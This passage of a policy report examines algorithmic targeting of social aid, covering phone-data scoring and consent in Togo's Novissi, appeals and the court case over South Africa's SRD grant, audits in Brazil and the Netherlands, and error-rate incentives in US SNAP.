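A government that expects to reuse a rule has more reason to be cautious about publishing it. Aiken and colleagues warn that people might game a simple rule, such as paying those who spend least on calls, if a programme used it repeatedly. Phone models have to be retrained for each emergency anyway, so the government could publish the old formula once payments end. Takaful is a harder case because families apply year after year. The Fund could still publish every indicator, say whether each one helps or hurts an application, and release past weights after each round. The Indonesian and Kenyan results suggest giving less weight to items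 that are easy to hide or fake.

### Phone records and consent in Togo

Both of Togo's mobile operators gave the researchers records. For each call or text, these included the two phone numbers, the time and the cell tower. For each mobile money transaction, they included the amount and type, as well as both phone numbers if the transfer was between people. The researchers also calculated features from account balances. The 2020 records covered 5.83 million phone numbers in a country of about 8 million people.

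Aiken and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure university servers with limited access. They acknowledge that this doesn't make people fully anonymous, since an attacker can often identify some of them from patterns in the records. A programme must also link the scores back to phone numbers before it can pay anyone.

The researchers obtained consent from everyone in their phone survey before matching their answers to phone records. They don't report asking other subscribers for consent, although the model scored everyone on the network. According to Kahn and colleagues, this is common, because operators control the data and local law often doesn't require consent.

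Novissi could have asked for permission in its registration menu and obtained records only for people who agreed. This would have limited the data to registrants and the people surveyed, but people would have had to wait for their scores, whereas Novissi paid successful applicants immediately. Asking permission also does little to protect people who need the aid too much to refuse. The World Bank says Takaful asks applicants for consent before the Fund looks at their government records. Human Rights Watch doubts that this consent is meaningful, because the Fund needs the records to assess an application.

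### What Togolese villagers said about privacy

Kahn and colleagues interviewed the 32 villagers in early 2023. Fifteen had received money from Novissi, 13 had registered without being paid, and four had not registered. In earlier pilot interviews, some people wrongly believed that operators recorded what callers said, so the researchers used picture cards to explain what phone records contain.

The villagers worried much more about their spouses and neighbours than about the government. Of the 15 people asked about phone records in detail, 11 raised the risk of losing control of their money, usually to a spouse, and six feared jealousy. One woman said that if she and her husband were on bad terms and he learned of her mobile money balance, he would take the money and she and her children would suffer. Several people said it was fine for the government to know the same facts because it was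 far away and might help them. Only one man described phones as a means of surveillance.

Thirteen people also discussed imagined government uses of phone records. All approved of finding the poorest people to give them money, and all rejected forcing the poor to work. Ten doubted that phone records would always give a true picture. One woman pointed out that the money in someone's account may belong to another person.

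These interviews can't establish how most Togolese people feel. Many participants initially thought the researchers were connected with Novissi, which may have made them more likely to describe the government as a source of help. Local officials helped recruit participants, and many interviews took place in public, where criticising the state may be difficult. Aiken and Blumenstock, who co-wrote the study, had also helped develop Novissi's model.

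Governments can also misuse phone data, though few villagers raised this risk. Human Rights Watch cites a report by Access Now, a digital rights group, that Jordan's government used its access to telecoms data to discourage protests in 2018. Kahn and colleagues recommend legal limits on how long phone data can be kept and used, along with screens and messages that don't reveal who receives aid.

Explaining a decision to an applicant can also reveal private information to others. A text that says "refused because of your mobile money balance" could reveal a woman's savings to a husband who shares her phone. A safer message would give only the decision and a number to call, and staff could explain the reason after checking the caller's identity.

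### What privacy protection costs in accuracy

One way to protect privacy is to collect less data. One of the Togo models used only the number and share of calls made in each prefecture. By the recall formula, it would find about 44% of the poor in the rural programme, compared with 47% for the full model. For the national programme, its correlation with consumption was 0.42, compared with 0.46 for the full model, which implies that it would find 47% of the poor instead of 49%.

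An operator could calculate these call counts itself without handing over anyone's contacts or mobile money records. The loss of two or three points of recall seems modest, but the model would then rely entirely on geography, and in Togo choosing recipients by area produced the largest gaps between groups.

Another method is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person. Aiken and colleagues call research on it promising but do not estimate how much it would reduce accuracy. Noise affects averages over thousands of people less than it affects a payment decision that depends on one person's score. If the noise varied as much as the scores, the rural model's correlation would fall from 0.41 to 0.29 and its recall from 47% to about 41%. This is only an illustration, because the noise needed depends on how strong the protection must be.

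### What a public notice should contain

A notice should reach people before they apply, in a form they can use. Novissi could have sent one out in local languages alongside its advertising. A notice should:

- name the ministry or agency responsible for the decisions and say that it uses a score or a data check;
- explain who qualifies, how many people the programme can pay and how it sets the cut-off;
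- list the data it uses, where they come from, what period they cover, who can see them and when the agency will delete them;
- give practical instructions, such as registering with the SIM card you normally use, and say how people without a phone can apply;
- state the expected errors in plain numbers, for example "we expect to miss about 53 of every 100 poor people who use a phone", and say who is left out of that figure;
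- say how to get the reason for a refusal in private, and where, how and by what date to challenge it;
- give a date for publishing the full formula and the measured error rates, or state exactly which parts will stay secret and why.

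## Appeals and the South African grant case

An appeal helps a refused applicant only if someone looks at the case afresh and can change the result. In South Africa, people refused the Social Relief of Distress grant filed about ten million appeals in one financial year, and about 1% succeeded. Two civil society groups took the government to court over the grant's checks and its appeals. They won in the High Court in January 2025, and the government appealed the ruling.

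### The parts of a working appeal

An appeal against an automated refusal needs six parts:

- Notice tells applicants that the programme has refused them, and where, how and by what date they can appeal.
- Reasons identify the record, rule or score behind the refusal. Nobody can answer "other income found", but an applicant can explain a deposit of R700 on 3 March.
- Applicants can submit evidence, including documents that the application form didn't ask for.
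- The decision-maker is not bound by the first result and has the authority and information to replace it.
- A deadline applies to the agency as well as to the applicant.
- Back payment covers the months that the applicant lost while waiting.

One missing part can make the rest of an appeals process useless. Applicants who don't know why the programme refused them can't tell which documents to send, and the documents make no difference if the official has to follow the score. Back payment matters most for monthly grants. If an appeal takes three months and brings only future payments, someone who qualified all along loses three months' money, and the agency spends less the longer it takes to decide.

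### Three kinds of complaint

Some people appeal because the data are wrong. A man who lost his job a year ago may still appear in a government database as employed. The remedy is to correct the record and decide again.

Others accept the data but object to the rule. Suppose a mother receives R700 from her child's father for school clothes. The bank record is accurate, but a rule that counts every deposit as income treats the child's money as hers. Fatima, the Jordanian woman with an Egyptian husband, had this kind of complaint against Takaful, and correcting a record could not have helped her. An appeal body can settle such a complaint only if it is allowed to make exceptions. Otherwise a minister or a court has to change the rule.

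A prediction can also be wrong for one person even when the data are right and the model works as designed. A Togolese farmer may be poorer than other people who use their phones the way he does. He needs a chance to show how he lives, for example through a home visit. Novissi's refusal message didn't tell people which of these complaints might apply to them.

Running the same check again resolves none of them. The false record is still in the database, the rule still counts the mother's deposit, and the farmer's phone records still produce the same score. Repeating the check helps only if someone has corrected the record in the meantime, which has to happen outside the appeal.

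### How the South African grant began and shrank

South Africa launched the grant in May 2020 as temporary pandemic relief of R350 a month for unemployed adults aged 18 to 59 who had no income and no other grant. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) reports that able-bodied adults of working age previously had no regular support beyond an unemployment insurance fund that covered less than 1% of those without work. The grant was worth 60% of the food poverty line, the official estimate of what it costs to eat enough.

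The fullest account of the rules is the High Court judgment, Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. From the start, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) could compare applications with bank information and with government databases, including those of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. In the database check, SASSA looks for the applicant on a list that suggests a job or other support. In the bank check, it adds up the money that came into the applicant's account that month and refuses anyone above a threshold, now R624 (about $39). It repeats the checks every month. The checks that Twala describes involve no trained model, although Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) discusses the case as a warning about AI.

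In April 2022 the government moved the grant from disaster law to ordinary social assistance law. It also dropped the requirement to be unemployed but cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. It began requiring people to apply online, and when the bank and database results conflicted, the bank result prevailed.

| | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
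| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

Twala blames the stricter criteria for the fall in recipients in April 2022. But the share of applicants approved didn't change, so the number of recipients halved because half as many people applied. Some may have known that they no longer qualified, and others may have been unable to apply online. An appeal process can't help either group, because they have no decision to appeal.

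Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the new rules in June 2022. In a settlement, the government raised the threshold to R624, which was then the food poverty line. Applications recovered but the refusal rate rose, so approvals stayed at around 8 million a month. Development Pathways finds no clear reason for this pattern. The budget could cover 10.5 million recipients, and the government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify.

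Twala also writes in the judgment that more than 16 million people benefited in the grant's initial stages, and the Wits University article repeats this, but the figure should not be used to measure the decline. Howson and colleagues put the number at 3.1 million by the end of 2020, and the Helen Suzman Foundation's *The Social Relief of Distress* gives an average of just under 5.7 million a month for the year to April 2021. These two figures differ, but both are far below 16 million, which is close to the number of applications in March 2022.

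### Appeals without new evidence

The government introduced electronic appeals in August 2021. At first, the R595 income threshold applied only on appeal, so an appeal examined something new. This difference disappeared once the bank check became decisive for the original application.

Under the current regulations, a refused applicant has 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal whose members the Minister of Social Development appoints. The applicant may not submit evidence or information that SASSA didn't have at the time of the application. The application form also accepts only the information it asks for, so a mother cannot prove at either stage that a deposit was for her child. According to The Citizen, a South African newspaper, people who appeal choose a reason from a list and wait up to 90 days for a text message.

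In August 2026, Herman van Eeden, counsel for SASSA and the Department of Social Development, argued before the Supreme Court of Appeal that applicants learn why they were refused and can then correct their details in the relevant database. He said the tribunal then checks the databases to see whether they qualified (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

This could work for someone whose record is wrong, if the office holding it corrects it in time. It can't help the mother, because her bank record is already correct. SASSA's stated reasons suggest that many applicants are in her position. In a survey of poor people who had missed out on the grant, 71% of refusals were for an "alternative income source", according to IEJ's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026). Applicants can't tell from that label which deposit led to the refusal, or why it should count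 as income.

The grant's appeals process has an independent tribunal and a deadline, but applicants can't add evidence and the tribunal consults the same kind of records as SASSA did. The tribunal's independence does little for applicants if its members have only the information that SASSA's computer already checked.

By 30 September 2022, the tribunal had received 3,595,147 appeals about the grant for the months of April to July, according to a ministerial reply published by People's Assembly, a website that follows Parliament. It had decided 516,442 of them, all concerning June, so people whom SASSA had refused for April were still waiting. The tribunal reported 2,591 appeals for all other social grants together, of which it had decided 1,014. Most of those concerned disability grants.

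About 1.17 million of the appeals were for April 2022. SASSA refused roughly 2.5 million applications that month, so nearly half of the refusals led to an appeal.

### Where the 99% and 33% come from

At the August 2026 hearing, Jason Brickhill, counsel for the claimants, told the judges that the tribunal refused 99% of about a million appeals a month. He also said that database errors might wrongly exclude up to 33% of applicants. News reports have repeated both figures.

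The department's own numbers support the 99% figure. The Citizen reports that the department approved roughly 112,000 of about ten million appeals in a financial year. The department described this as around 2%, but it is 1.1%. SASSA decides each month separately, so one person refused all year could account for twelve of these appeals.

A rejection rate this high has two possible explanations. Nearly all the original refusals may have been correct, as John Mokoele, the department's director of social assistance appeals, believes. He credits better data validation with detecting people who don't qualify. Or the tribunal may be repeating the check on the same data and getting the same answer, which would produce a 99% rejection rate however many of the refusals were wrong. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. But if one in ten appeals had come from someone who qualified,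 a working process would have approved a million, about nine times as many as the tribunal did.

The 33% figure is harder to trace because Brickhill attributed it only to "some of the sources". The nearest match is a 35% estimate that the claimants put before the High Court. It came from an October 2021 report by the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit (SALDRU) and a team at the National Treasury. Officials had told the researchers that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Because South Africans often move in and out of work, the researchers inferred that the checks wrongly refused 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants. SALDRU's *A contentious grant for the post-SRD era* (2021) describes what appears to be the same project, a collaboration with the Treasury on what should replace the grant.

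This estimate is awkward for the government because its own Treasury helped produce it. But it is an inference from the age of the data, and nobody counted the people who were wrongly refused. It also describes the 2021 rules, when having a job disqualified an applicant and the bank check was not yet decisive. The estimate is an exclusion error rate, which is a share of eligible people, whereas Brickhill presented his 33% as a share of all applicants.

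More recent evidence comes from the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank and one of the claimants. Howson and colleagues at the IEJ surveyed 900 people who lived below the upper poverty line and had missed out on the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. On average, 76% of them met the criteria each month. SASSA cited a failed identity check for 10.6% of refusals, while the IEJ found that 2.5% of respondents lacked a valid identity document.

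The 76% is not a national error rate, because the survey left out better-off refused applicants, whom SASSA was more likely to have refused correctly, and organisations that campaign on the grant helped to distribute it online. The 89.7% "erroneous exclusion rate" that Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reports from this survey is not a national figure either. The IEJ had looked for people the grant had missed, so few of them were likely to be receiving it. Still, the survey easily found hundreds of eligible people among the refused, which makes it hard to believe that 99% of appeals deserve to fail.

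### What the High Court decided

The IEJ and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, began their case in July 2023. Lawyers from SERI represent them. SERI's case page, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*, lists nine objections, including the online-only form and the failure to pay people whom SASSA had approved. According to IEJ (2025), 79 applicants gave sworn statements.

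Judge Leonard Twala heard the case in October 2024 and ruled on 23 January 2025. Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable. The government argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date. Twala called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government. He found that the bank check ignores the purpose of a deposit and the fact that relatives often share an account. He noted that SASSA had itself called the check a blunt instrument in its reports.

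Twala agreed with the Treasury that a programme spending public money needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments. But he concluded that the government was using them to save money by keeping eligible people out. The claimants had argued that the Department of Social Development had admitted this, while the Treasury insisted that the measures existed only to exclude people who didn't qualify. Twala pointed to the gap between the 18.3 million people the government thought were eligible and the 10.5 million it had budgeted for. The government argued that the money had never run out, but Twala attributed this to the barriers.

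His main orders were these:

- SASSA must accept applications at its offices as well as online.
- "Income" means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. "Financial support" means other regular money that benefits the person and that they have a legal right to receive.
- The regulations that authorise the database check and the bank check are invalid.
- Applicants may submit new evidence on appeal.
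- The government may not make payments depend on whether the year's allocation has run out.
- SASSA's failure to pay approved applicants is unlawful. Between 10% and 15% of them went unpaid each month, and SASSA had four months to produce a plan to fix this.
- The R624 threshold and the R370 grant are too low to be constitutional, and the minister had four months to produce a plan for raising them.

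The government had asked for about two years to fix the problems. Twala thought this was too long for people who don't know where their next meal will come from.

Twala rejected the claimants' objection to two questions on the application form about how people support themselves. He found the questions legitimate, which is consistent with the rest of his ruling that SASSA may ask about gifts and loans but may not treat them as income.

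The court allowed people to submit new evidence on appeal by deleting one word from the regulation. The government has least reason to resist this part of the ruling, because its lawyers had conceded in court that appeals were too narrow and did not oppose widening them. New evidence would let the mother prove what her R700 was for, and the new definition of income would require the tribunal to accept her explanation. She needs both changes, because without the new definition the tribunal could believe her and still have to refuse her.

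The orders against the checks are more drastic. The claimants had proposed a narrower alternative, that SASSA ignore the bank results until it fixed four defects: counting money that is neither income nor support, recording income where none arrived, counting transfers within a household twice, and ignoring changes in income over time. Twala instead struck down the provisions that authorise the checks. This leaves SASSA with two of the methods listed in the regulation, the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. The Treasury had warned that without the bank check the grant would in effect become universal. That is probably an exaggeration, since some people will answer honestly, but SASSA would have no easy way to catch those who don't.

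### The state's appeal

Twala (2025) gave the government leave to appeal that March. He explained that the case was complex and serious enough to deserve the higher court's attention, in a ruling quoted in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025). The old rules have stayed in use. *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (IEJ, 2026) reports that SASSA still checks bank accounts every month and that the threshold is still R624, although the food poverty line has risen to R855.

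The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in Bloemfontein on 25 August 2026. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, argued that the High Court had told the government how to spend its money without properly weighing the evidence that there was none to spare. Marcus estimated that the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the threshold rose, according to Damons (2026) in *South Africa*. Roberts, covering the same hearing, gives the upper figure as R109 billion.

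Correcting wrongful refusals would account for less than half of that cost. At R370 a month, paying all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion a year, R44 billion more than paying the 8.5 million who receive the grant now. That increase is less than half of even the lowest estimate, so the rest must come mainly from a larger grant or a higher threshold. Brickhill complained that the Treasury had presented the largest possible sums without context, when his clients were asking for gradual increases. He pointed out that the R20 rise in 2024 cost less than 1% of the social assistance budget.

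About 15 million people are on the grant's system, and Van Eeden warned that replacing automated checks with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis". He added that if the court changed the method, payments would stop while the department redesigned the programme. He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but relied on appeals to correct this, which is a weak answer when about 1% of appeals succeed.

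Judge Pieter Meyer asked the government why SASSA's offices could not help people who can't afford a phone, and Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when applications first went online. The government pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach. Brickhill replied that the kiosks were being piloted at only some offices. In earlier court papers, according to allAfrica, the department had argued that applicants' complaints on the social network X showed that there was no barrier to getting online. But people without internet access could not have posted there, and 21.4% of South African households had no access in 2023.

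The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as a friend of the court, argued that an automated decision about survival support requires individual, intelligible reasons. If the judges adopt that standard, a label such as "alternative income source" would not meet it.

The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled as of 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and, at the Treasury's insistence, postponed a decision on a permanent replacement until the court rules.

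The IEJ and Context both report that the Treasury has made SASSA's funding conditional on applying similar checks to other grants, including those for children and pensioners. The finance ministry told Context that cross-checking several databases is increasingly necessary to avoid incorrect payments and double claims. The ministry has a point about double claims, which a database can detect fairly well, but it is harder to tell from a database whether a deposit was a loan.

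### How many officials an appeal needs

To address Van Eeden's worry about staffing, the following illustrative calculation uses the size of Novissi's rural phase in Togo and invented figures for appeals.

The budget left 71% of the 154,238 registrants unpaid, or about 109,500 people. If a fifth of them appealed and an official spent 20 minutes on each case, the roughly 21,900 appeals would take 7,300 hours. That would occupy four officials for a year, at 1,800 working hours each.

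Four salaries are a small expense for a programme with $4 million to give away, but appeals in an emergency can't take a year. To finish within a month, the government would need about 49 officials. Less hopeful assumptions also increase the workload quickly. If half of the people refused aid appealed, roughly as in South Africa in April 2022, the work would take ten officer-years. If each of those appeals also took an hour because someone had to phone a village chief, it would take thirty officer-years.

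A program also needs money to pay people who win appeals. Novissi's rural phase had a fixed budget, so nothing would have been left after the first round for people who won later. The error rates of Togo's phone model imply that about 22% of the refused registrants were among the poorest 29%. If they appealed as often as other refused registrants, about 4,700 appeals should succeed. Paying them $89 each would cost about $420,000, or roughly a tenth of the budget.

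The programme would have to hold this money back at the start and make about 4,700 fewer payments in the first round. Only about 47% of first-round payments went to the poorest group, so those payments would reach about 2,200 people in that group. The same money would reach 4,700 of them through appeals if officials judged every case correctly. Real officials would do worse, and they would need a way to establish within 20 minutes how poor an applicant is.

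South Africa has far more appeals to review. At 20 minutes each, a million appeals a month would occupy about 2,200 full-time officials. Van Eeden is right that SASSA can't give every refusal this kind of attention. But the number of appeals depends on the rules. If SASSA stopped counting loans and child maintenance as income, it would settle a very large number of complaints at once, and officials could spend their time on cases that depend on individual facts.

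### Errors that appeals leave alone

Appeals correct exclusion errors but almost never inclusion errors. A person paid by mistake has no reason to complain, and a refused applicant usually doesn't know who else got money or how poor they are. Neighbours sometimes report each other, but a programme that relies on this invites false accusations. Each successful appeal therefore adds a payment without removing one, which gives a ministry short of money a reason to make appeals difficult.

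The people who appeal are also not a representative sample of those wrongly refused. In South Africa an appeal requires the internet, the phone number used for the application and a security PIN sent to that number. Someone who applied on a borrowed phone may have trouble with all three. Many of the 7.7 million applicants who disappeared between March and April 2022 may not even have managed to reapply. Others don't appeal because they expect to lose. As Mokoele said of the grant's applicants, "Most appellants now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results".

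Appeal rates depend on how easy it is to appeal as well as on how often a system makes mistakes, so officials who treat a low rate as a sign of accuracy may be misled. Suppose two programmes each refuse 1,000 people. The first wrongly refuses 100 and makes appealing easy, so half of them appeal. The second wrongly refuses 400 but accepts appeals only online and takes months to answer, so a tenth of them appeal. The second programme receives 40 justified appeals, fewer than the first programme's 50, although it wrongly refused four times as many people.

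## Audits and human review

Auditors have to look for the people whom a programme wrongly refused, including those who never appealed, to count them. Many governments also promise that an official will review the computer's decisions, assuming that the official will catch its mistakes.

### What to measure before, during and after payment

Before launch, analysts can test a model on surveyed households left out of its training data, as Aiken and colleagues did for Togo. The test should assume the number of payments the programme can afford. Analysts should report the exclusion error rate separately for women, men and each region, which Togo's fairness audit did not do. They should also include households that the model can't score, and count the poor ones as missed if the programme would refuse them. They should compare the model with the simplest available rule, such as paying farm workers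 first.

Once payments start, the programme can count its refusals every week by reason, place and sex. Officials can use these counts to decide where to look for errors, but the counts don't measure error, because nobody knows how poor the applicants really are. In rural Novissi, a weekly count could have revealed the many SIM cards without a call history while registration was still open. If refusals double in one canton in a week but stay the same in neighbouring cantons, the likely cause is a broken data feed, since poverty rarely changes that fast.

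After the payments, interviewers visit a random sample of households across the whole area and measure how poor they are. The sample must include people the programme refused and people who never applied. In rural Togo, a survey of scored applicants would have missed the many poor people who dropped out before scoring. Interviewers also have to find households in person, to include those without phones. They need to allow for the effect of the aid, since a family that has just received $89 will look less poor than it did when the programme chose it.

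Payment records can't replace this survey because the exclusion error rate depends on the total number of poor people, which the records don't include. In the hypothetical programme with 10,000 applicants, an auditor who visited all 2,900 recipients would find that 1,363 were poor. If they were the only poor people, the programme reached everyone it should have. If there were 2,900 poor people, it missed 53% of them, and if there were 10,000, it missed 86%.

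### How many households to interview

The number of poor households an audit needs depends on how precise the estimate has to be:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *p* is the expected exclusion error rate and *e* is the margin of error. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its average. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 384.2, so the audit needs about 385 poor households.

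Measuring exclusion errors takes more interviews than measuring inclusion errors, which makes it easy to cut from an audit. Auditors can estimate an inclusion error rate near 50% with 385 visits, all to people on the payment list. To measure exclusion with the same precision, they need to find about 385 poor households, but they don't know in advance which households are poor. If 29% are, they have to interview about 1,325 randomly chosen households, more than three times as many.

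Visiting 1,325 scattered households is expensive, so survey teams usually choose a set of villages and interview several households in each. But neighbours often share the same problems, such as poor phone coverage, and each extra interview in a village adds less information. The sample has to grow by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of poor households interviewed per village, and *r* measures how alike neighbours are, from 0 to 1. If the audit interviews 20 households in each village, about 5.8 of them would be poor, so *m* is about 5.8. If *r* is 0.1, the factor is 1.48, and the audit needs about 1,960 households in 98 villages. At J-PAL's screening cost of $10 to $50 per household, the audit would cost between $20,000 and $98,000, or at most 2.5% of rural Novissi's budget. The upper figure is more realistic, because measuring consumption takes longer than screening.

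Comparing groups takes a larger sample. If women head 23% of poor households, interviewers would need about 5,760 households to measure the error for that group within 5 points, or about 1,440 to measure it within 10 points, before any allowance for clustering. The smaller survey is good enough to reveal a large gap, which is the most urgent kind to fix.

### Leaving some borderline payments to chance

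A programme can also learn about people it would normally refuse by paying a few of them at random. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend this mainly on grounds of fairness. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who argues that a person's claim to something scarce doesn't disappear because somebody else's is slightly stronger. An applicant just past the cut-off has no chance under a strict ranking, but a lottery gives her one, which Broome considers the next best thing to receiving the good.

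Rural Novissi had money for about 44,700 people. The government could have paid the 42,500 with the lowest scores and drawn the other 2,200 by lot from the next 4,400, each with an even chance. Because only luck separated winners from losers, researchers could then have compared the two groups to learn what the money did for recipients. About 1,100 of the winners would have been people who would have missed out under a strict ranking, so routine visits to recipients would have included some of them. Researchers would have learned nothing from the lottery about poor people whose scores were far from the cut-off, so the programme would still have needed the survey.

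Allocating some places by lottery can reduce accuracy only slightly. Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, with places for a quarter of them. They gave half the places to those with the highest predicted risk of staying out of work for a year, and drew lots for the rest among people close to the cut-off. Strict ranking had a precision of 63.3%, and the lottery lowered it by 0.8%.

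Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that a lottery is very unfair if someone with a strong claim loses to someone with a weak one. Jain and colleagues accept this for extreme cases, so they limit the draw to the middle of the ranking. A milder objection remains, because in the Novissi example 1,100 people would lose a payment to applicants rated slightly less poor, and an official would have to tell them that they lost by chance. This seems acceptable with a phone score that correlates at about 0.4 with poverty, because the score can barely distinguish people so close together. The objection would be stronger if the programme had an accurate household survey. Either way, the draw has to be public, or officials could use it to hide favouritism.

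Lotteries are more valuable when several programmes rely on the same data, because strict ranking may exclude the same misjudged family from all of them. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) found that ranking people by priority also leads to stark disparities in who gets help when money is very short.

### Brazil: good data on payments, little on refusals

In April 2020 Brazil created the Auxílio Emergencial, which paid R$600 a month to people without formal income. Some applied through an app, while others were already in the social registry. Dataprev, a state-owned data company, checked both groups against government databases. Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), began monitoring the programme within weeks.

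One group of TCU auditors applied the legal criteria to people in the 2019 national household survey and estimated that 53.2 million people qualified. They also estimated that the government might have wrongly paid 8.1 million people and wrongly refused 2.3 million, according to TCU's *Relatório de Acompanhamento*. A second group checked each person on the April payment list against other records and found, among other things, 194,182 recipients who already had a social security pension or benefit.

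The second group had also planned to look for eligible people who had not been paid. The ministry had signed an agreement in May to supply the data promptly. Despite repeated requests, the list of app applicants, the results of the eligibility checks and the file of appeals did not arrive in time for the first report. The auditors wrote that the delays hampered their analysis of exclusion errors. The checks they could run with the most confidence all concerned wrongful payments.

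TCU's final summary, *Balanço da Fiscalização do Auxílio Emergencial* (2022), concludes that the aid was timely and reached workers without formal income, but that about R$54 billion of the R$293 billion paid was improper. By August 2020, auditors across the country had used data matching to find 3.7 million people who should not have received the money. Survey data suggested a total of 7.3 million. Many of those not found by data matching probably broke rules that auditors could not check against any database, such as the limits on informal earnings and on the number of recipients per family.

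Even 7.3 million may be too low a count of the people wrongly paid. TCU calculated it by subtracting the 60.5 million people it considered eligible from the 67.8 million who received money. Every eligible person who went unpaid reduces the difference by one. If there were 2.3 million of them, the government wrongly paid 9.6 million people. If the two kinds of error were equal in number, the difference would be zero, just as it would be if the programme had made no errors.

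The government had adopted, or begun to adopt, 16 of the court's 30 proposals. They included using more databases and rechecking recipients monthly. The first recheck removed 591,000 people. Nearly all the adopted measures that the court lists dealt with wrongful payments. The government did not adopt a proposal to let people challenge decisions through the national network of social assistance offices, but it also passed over some measures against overpayment, such as an annual income declaration.

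### How Dutch auditors inspect algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has concentrated on whether agencies control their software properly. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported that the algorithms examined were not black boxes and that auditors could analyse them. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court first had to draw up basic requirements, because the government had none. It then chose nine algorithms in current use, looking for a large effect on the public and a high risk of misuse.

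Six of the nine algorithms failed the audit. Six of the organisations didn't know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. Weak IT controls put two agencies at risk, the one that gave businesses Covid support and the one that awarded housing benefit. The police had not checked a crime-forecasting system for bias. The identity data office had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photos and couldn't check the accuracy of the results itself.

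Outside researchers or companies often build an aid ministry's model, so the ministry could easily end up in the same position as the identity data office. If it can't run the model itself, it can't check a disputed score. But an agency could meet every requirement on access, documentation and contracts and still refuse half the people in need, so an inspection of those requirements must be paired with a survey to find out who went unpaid.

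Auditors also have to know which systems exist. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the public register. Agencies assess the risk of their own systems, and Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, said in the Court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that they have an incentive to choose "minimal risk" because fewer requirements then apply.

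### When only one kind of error costs money

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is a permanent food aid programme, not an emergency one, but it is a good example of how officials respond when only one kind of error carries a financial penalty. Its official payment error rate combines overpayments and underpayments. The US agriculture department put the rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). The federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits, but under a 2025 law, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of it. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports a Brookings finding that this could affect 35 states, based on their 2025 rates.

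This rate doesn't include families who qualify but are refused. Suppose a state issues $1 billion in benefits, $62 million of it in error. Its rate is 6.2%, so it owes 5% of the total, or $50 million. The state then demands more paperwork and turns away families who would have received $50 million, $10 million of it in error. It now issues $950 million, $52 million of it in error. Its rate drops to 5.5% and it owes nothing, although the families it turned away should have received $40 million.

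Several states have bought AI systems to lower their error rates. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes these systems as untested, and advocates told Axios that there is little evidence of safeguards (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). According to Blake, Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months before caseworkers approved them. It identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case by mistake. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS and says the system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, points out that the 2025 figures mostly describe operations before the new law, so it is too early to tell whether such tools lower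 the official rates.

The federal government audits refusals separately. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service calculates a case and procedural error rate, which covers wrong decisions to deny or stop benefits, skipped procedures, unclear notices and late action. For fiscal year 2024, the agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists rates of 18.40% for Idaho, 49.83% for Michigan and 82.30% for Georgia. Many of Georgia's errors may have been faulty notices, so its rate doesn't mean that 82% of the families it refused were eligible. The rates are still high enough to deserve attention, but the new cost-sharing does not depend on them.

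Even this audit may miss some wrongful refusals. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* describes a study by Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East of about a decade of one state's records. The state refused 35% of new applications because people hadn't completed the process, not because it had found them ineligible. At renewal, the figure was 32%, and people with no earnings, who very likely still qualified, were refused no less often. In such cases, an official can follow every procedure and still leave an eligible family without food aid. A government that penalises wrongful payments therefore needs an equally large penalty for wrongful refusals, based on a survey of the people it refused.

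### Does human review make automated decisions safe?

Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that caseworkers, not software, make the final decision. The argument that this protects applicants depends on reviewers noticing the system's errors, having better information than the system, and feeling free to overrule it. Ben Green's review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight they're assigned. Green warns that the policies create a false sense of security and can help agencies justify using faulty systems.

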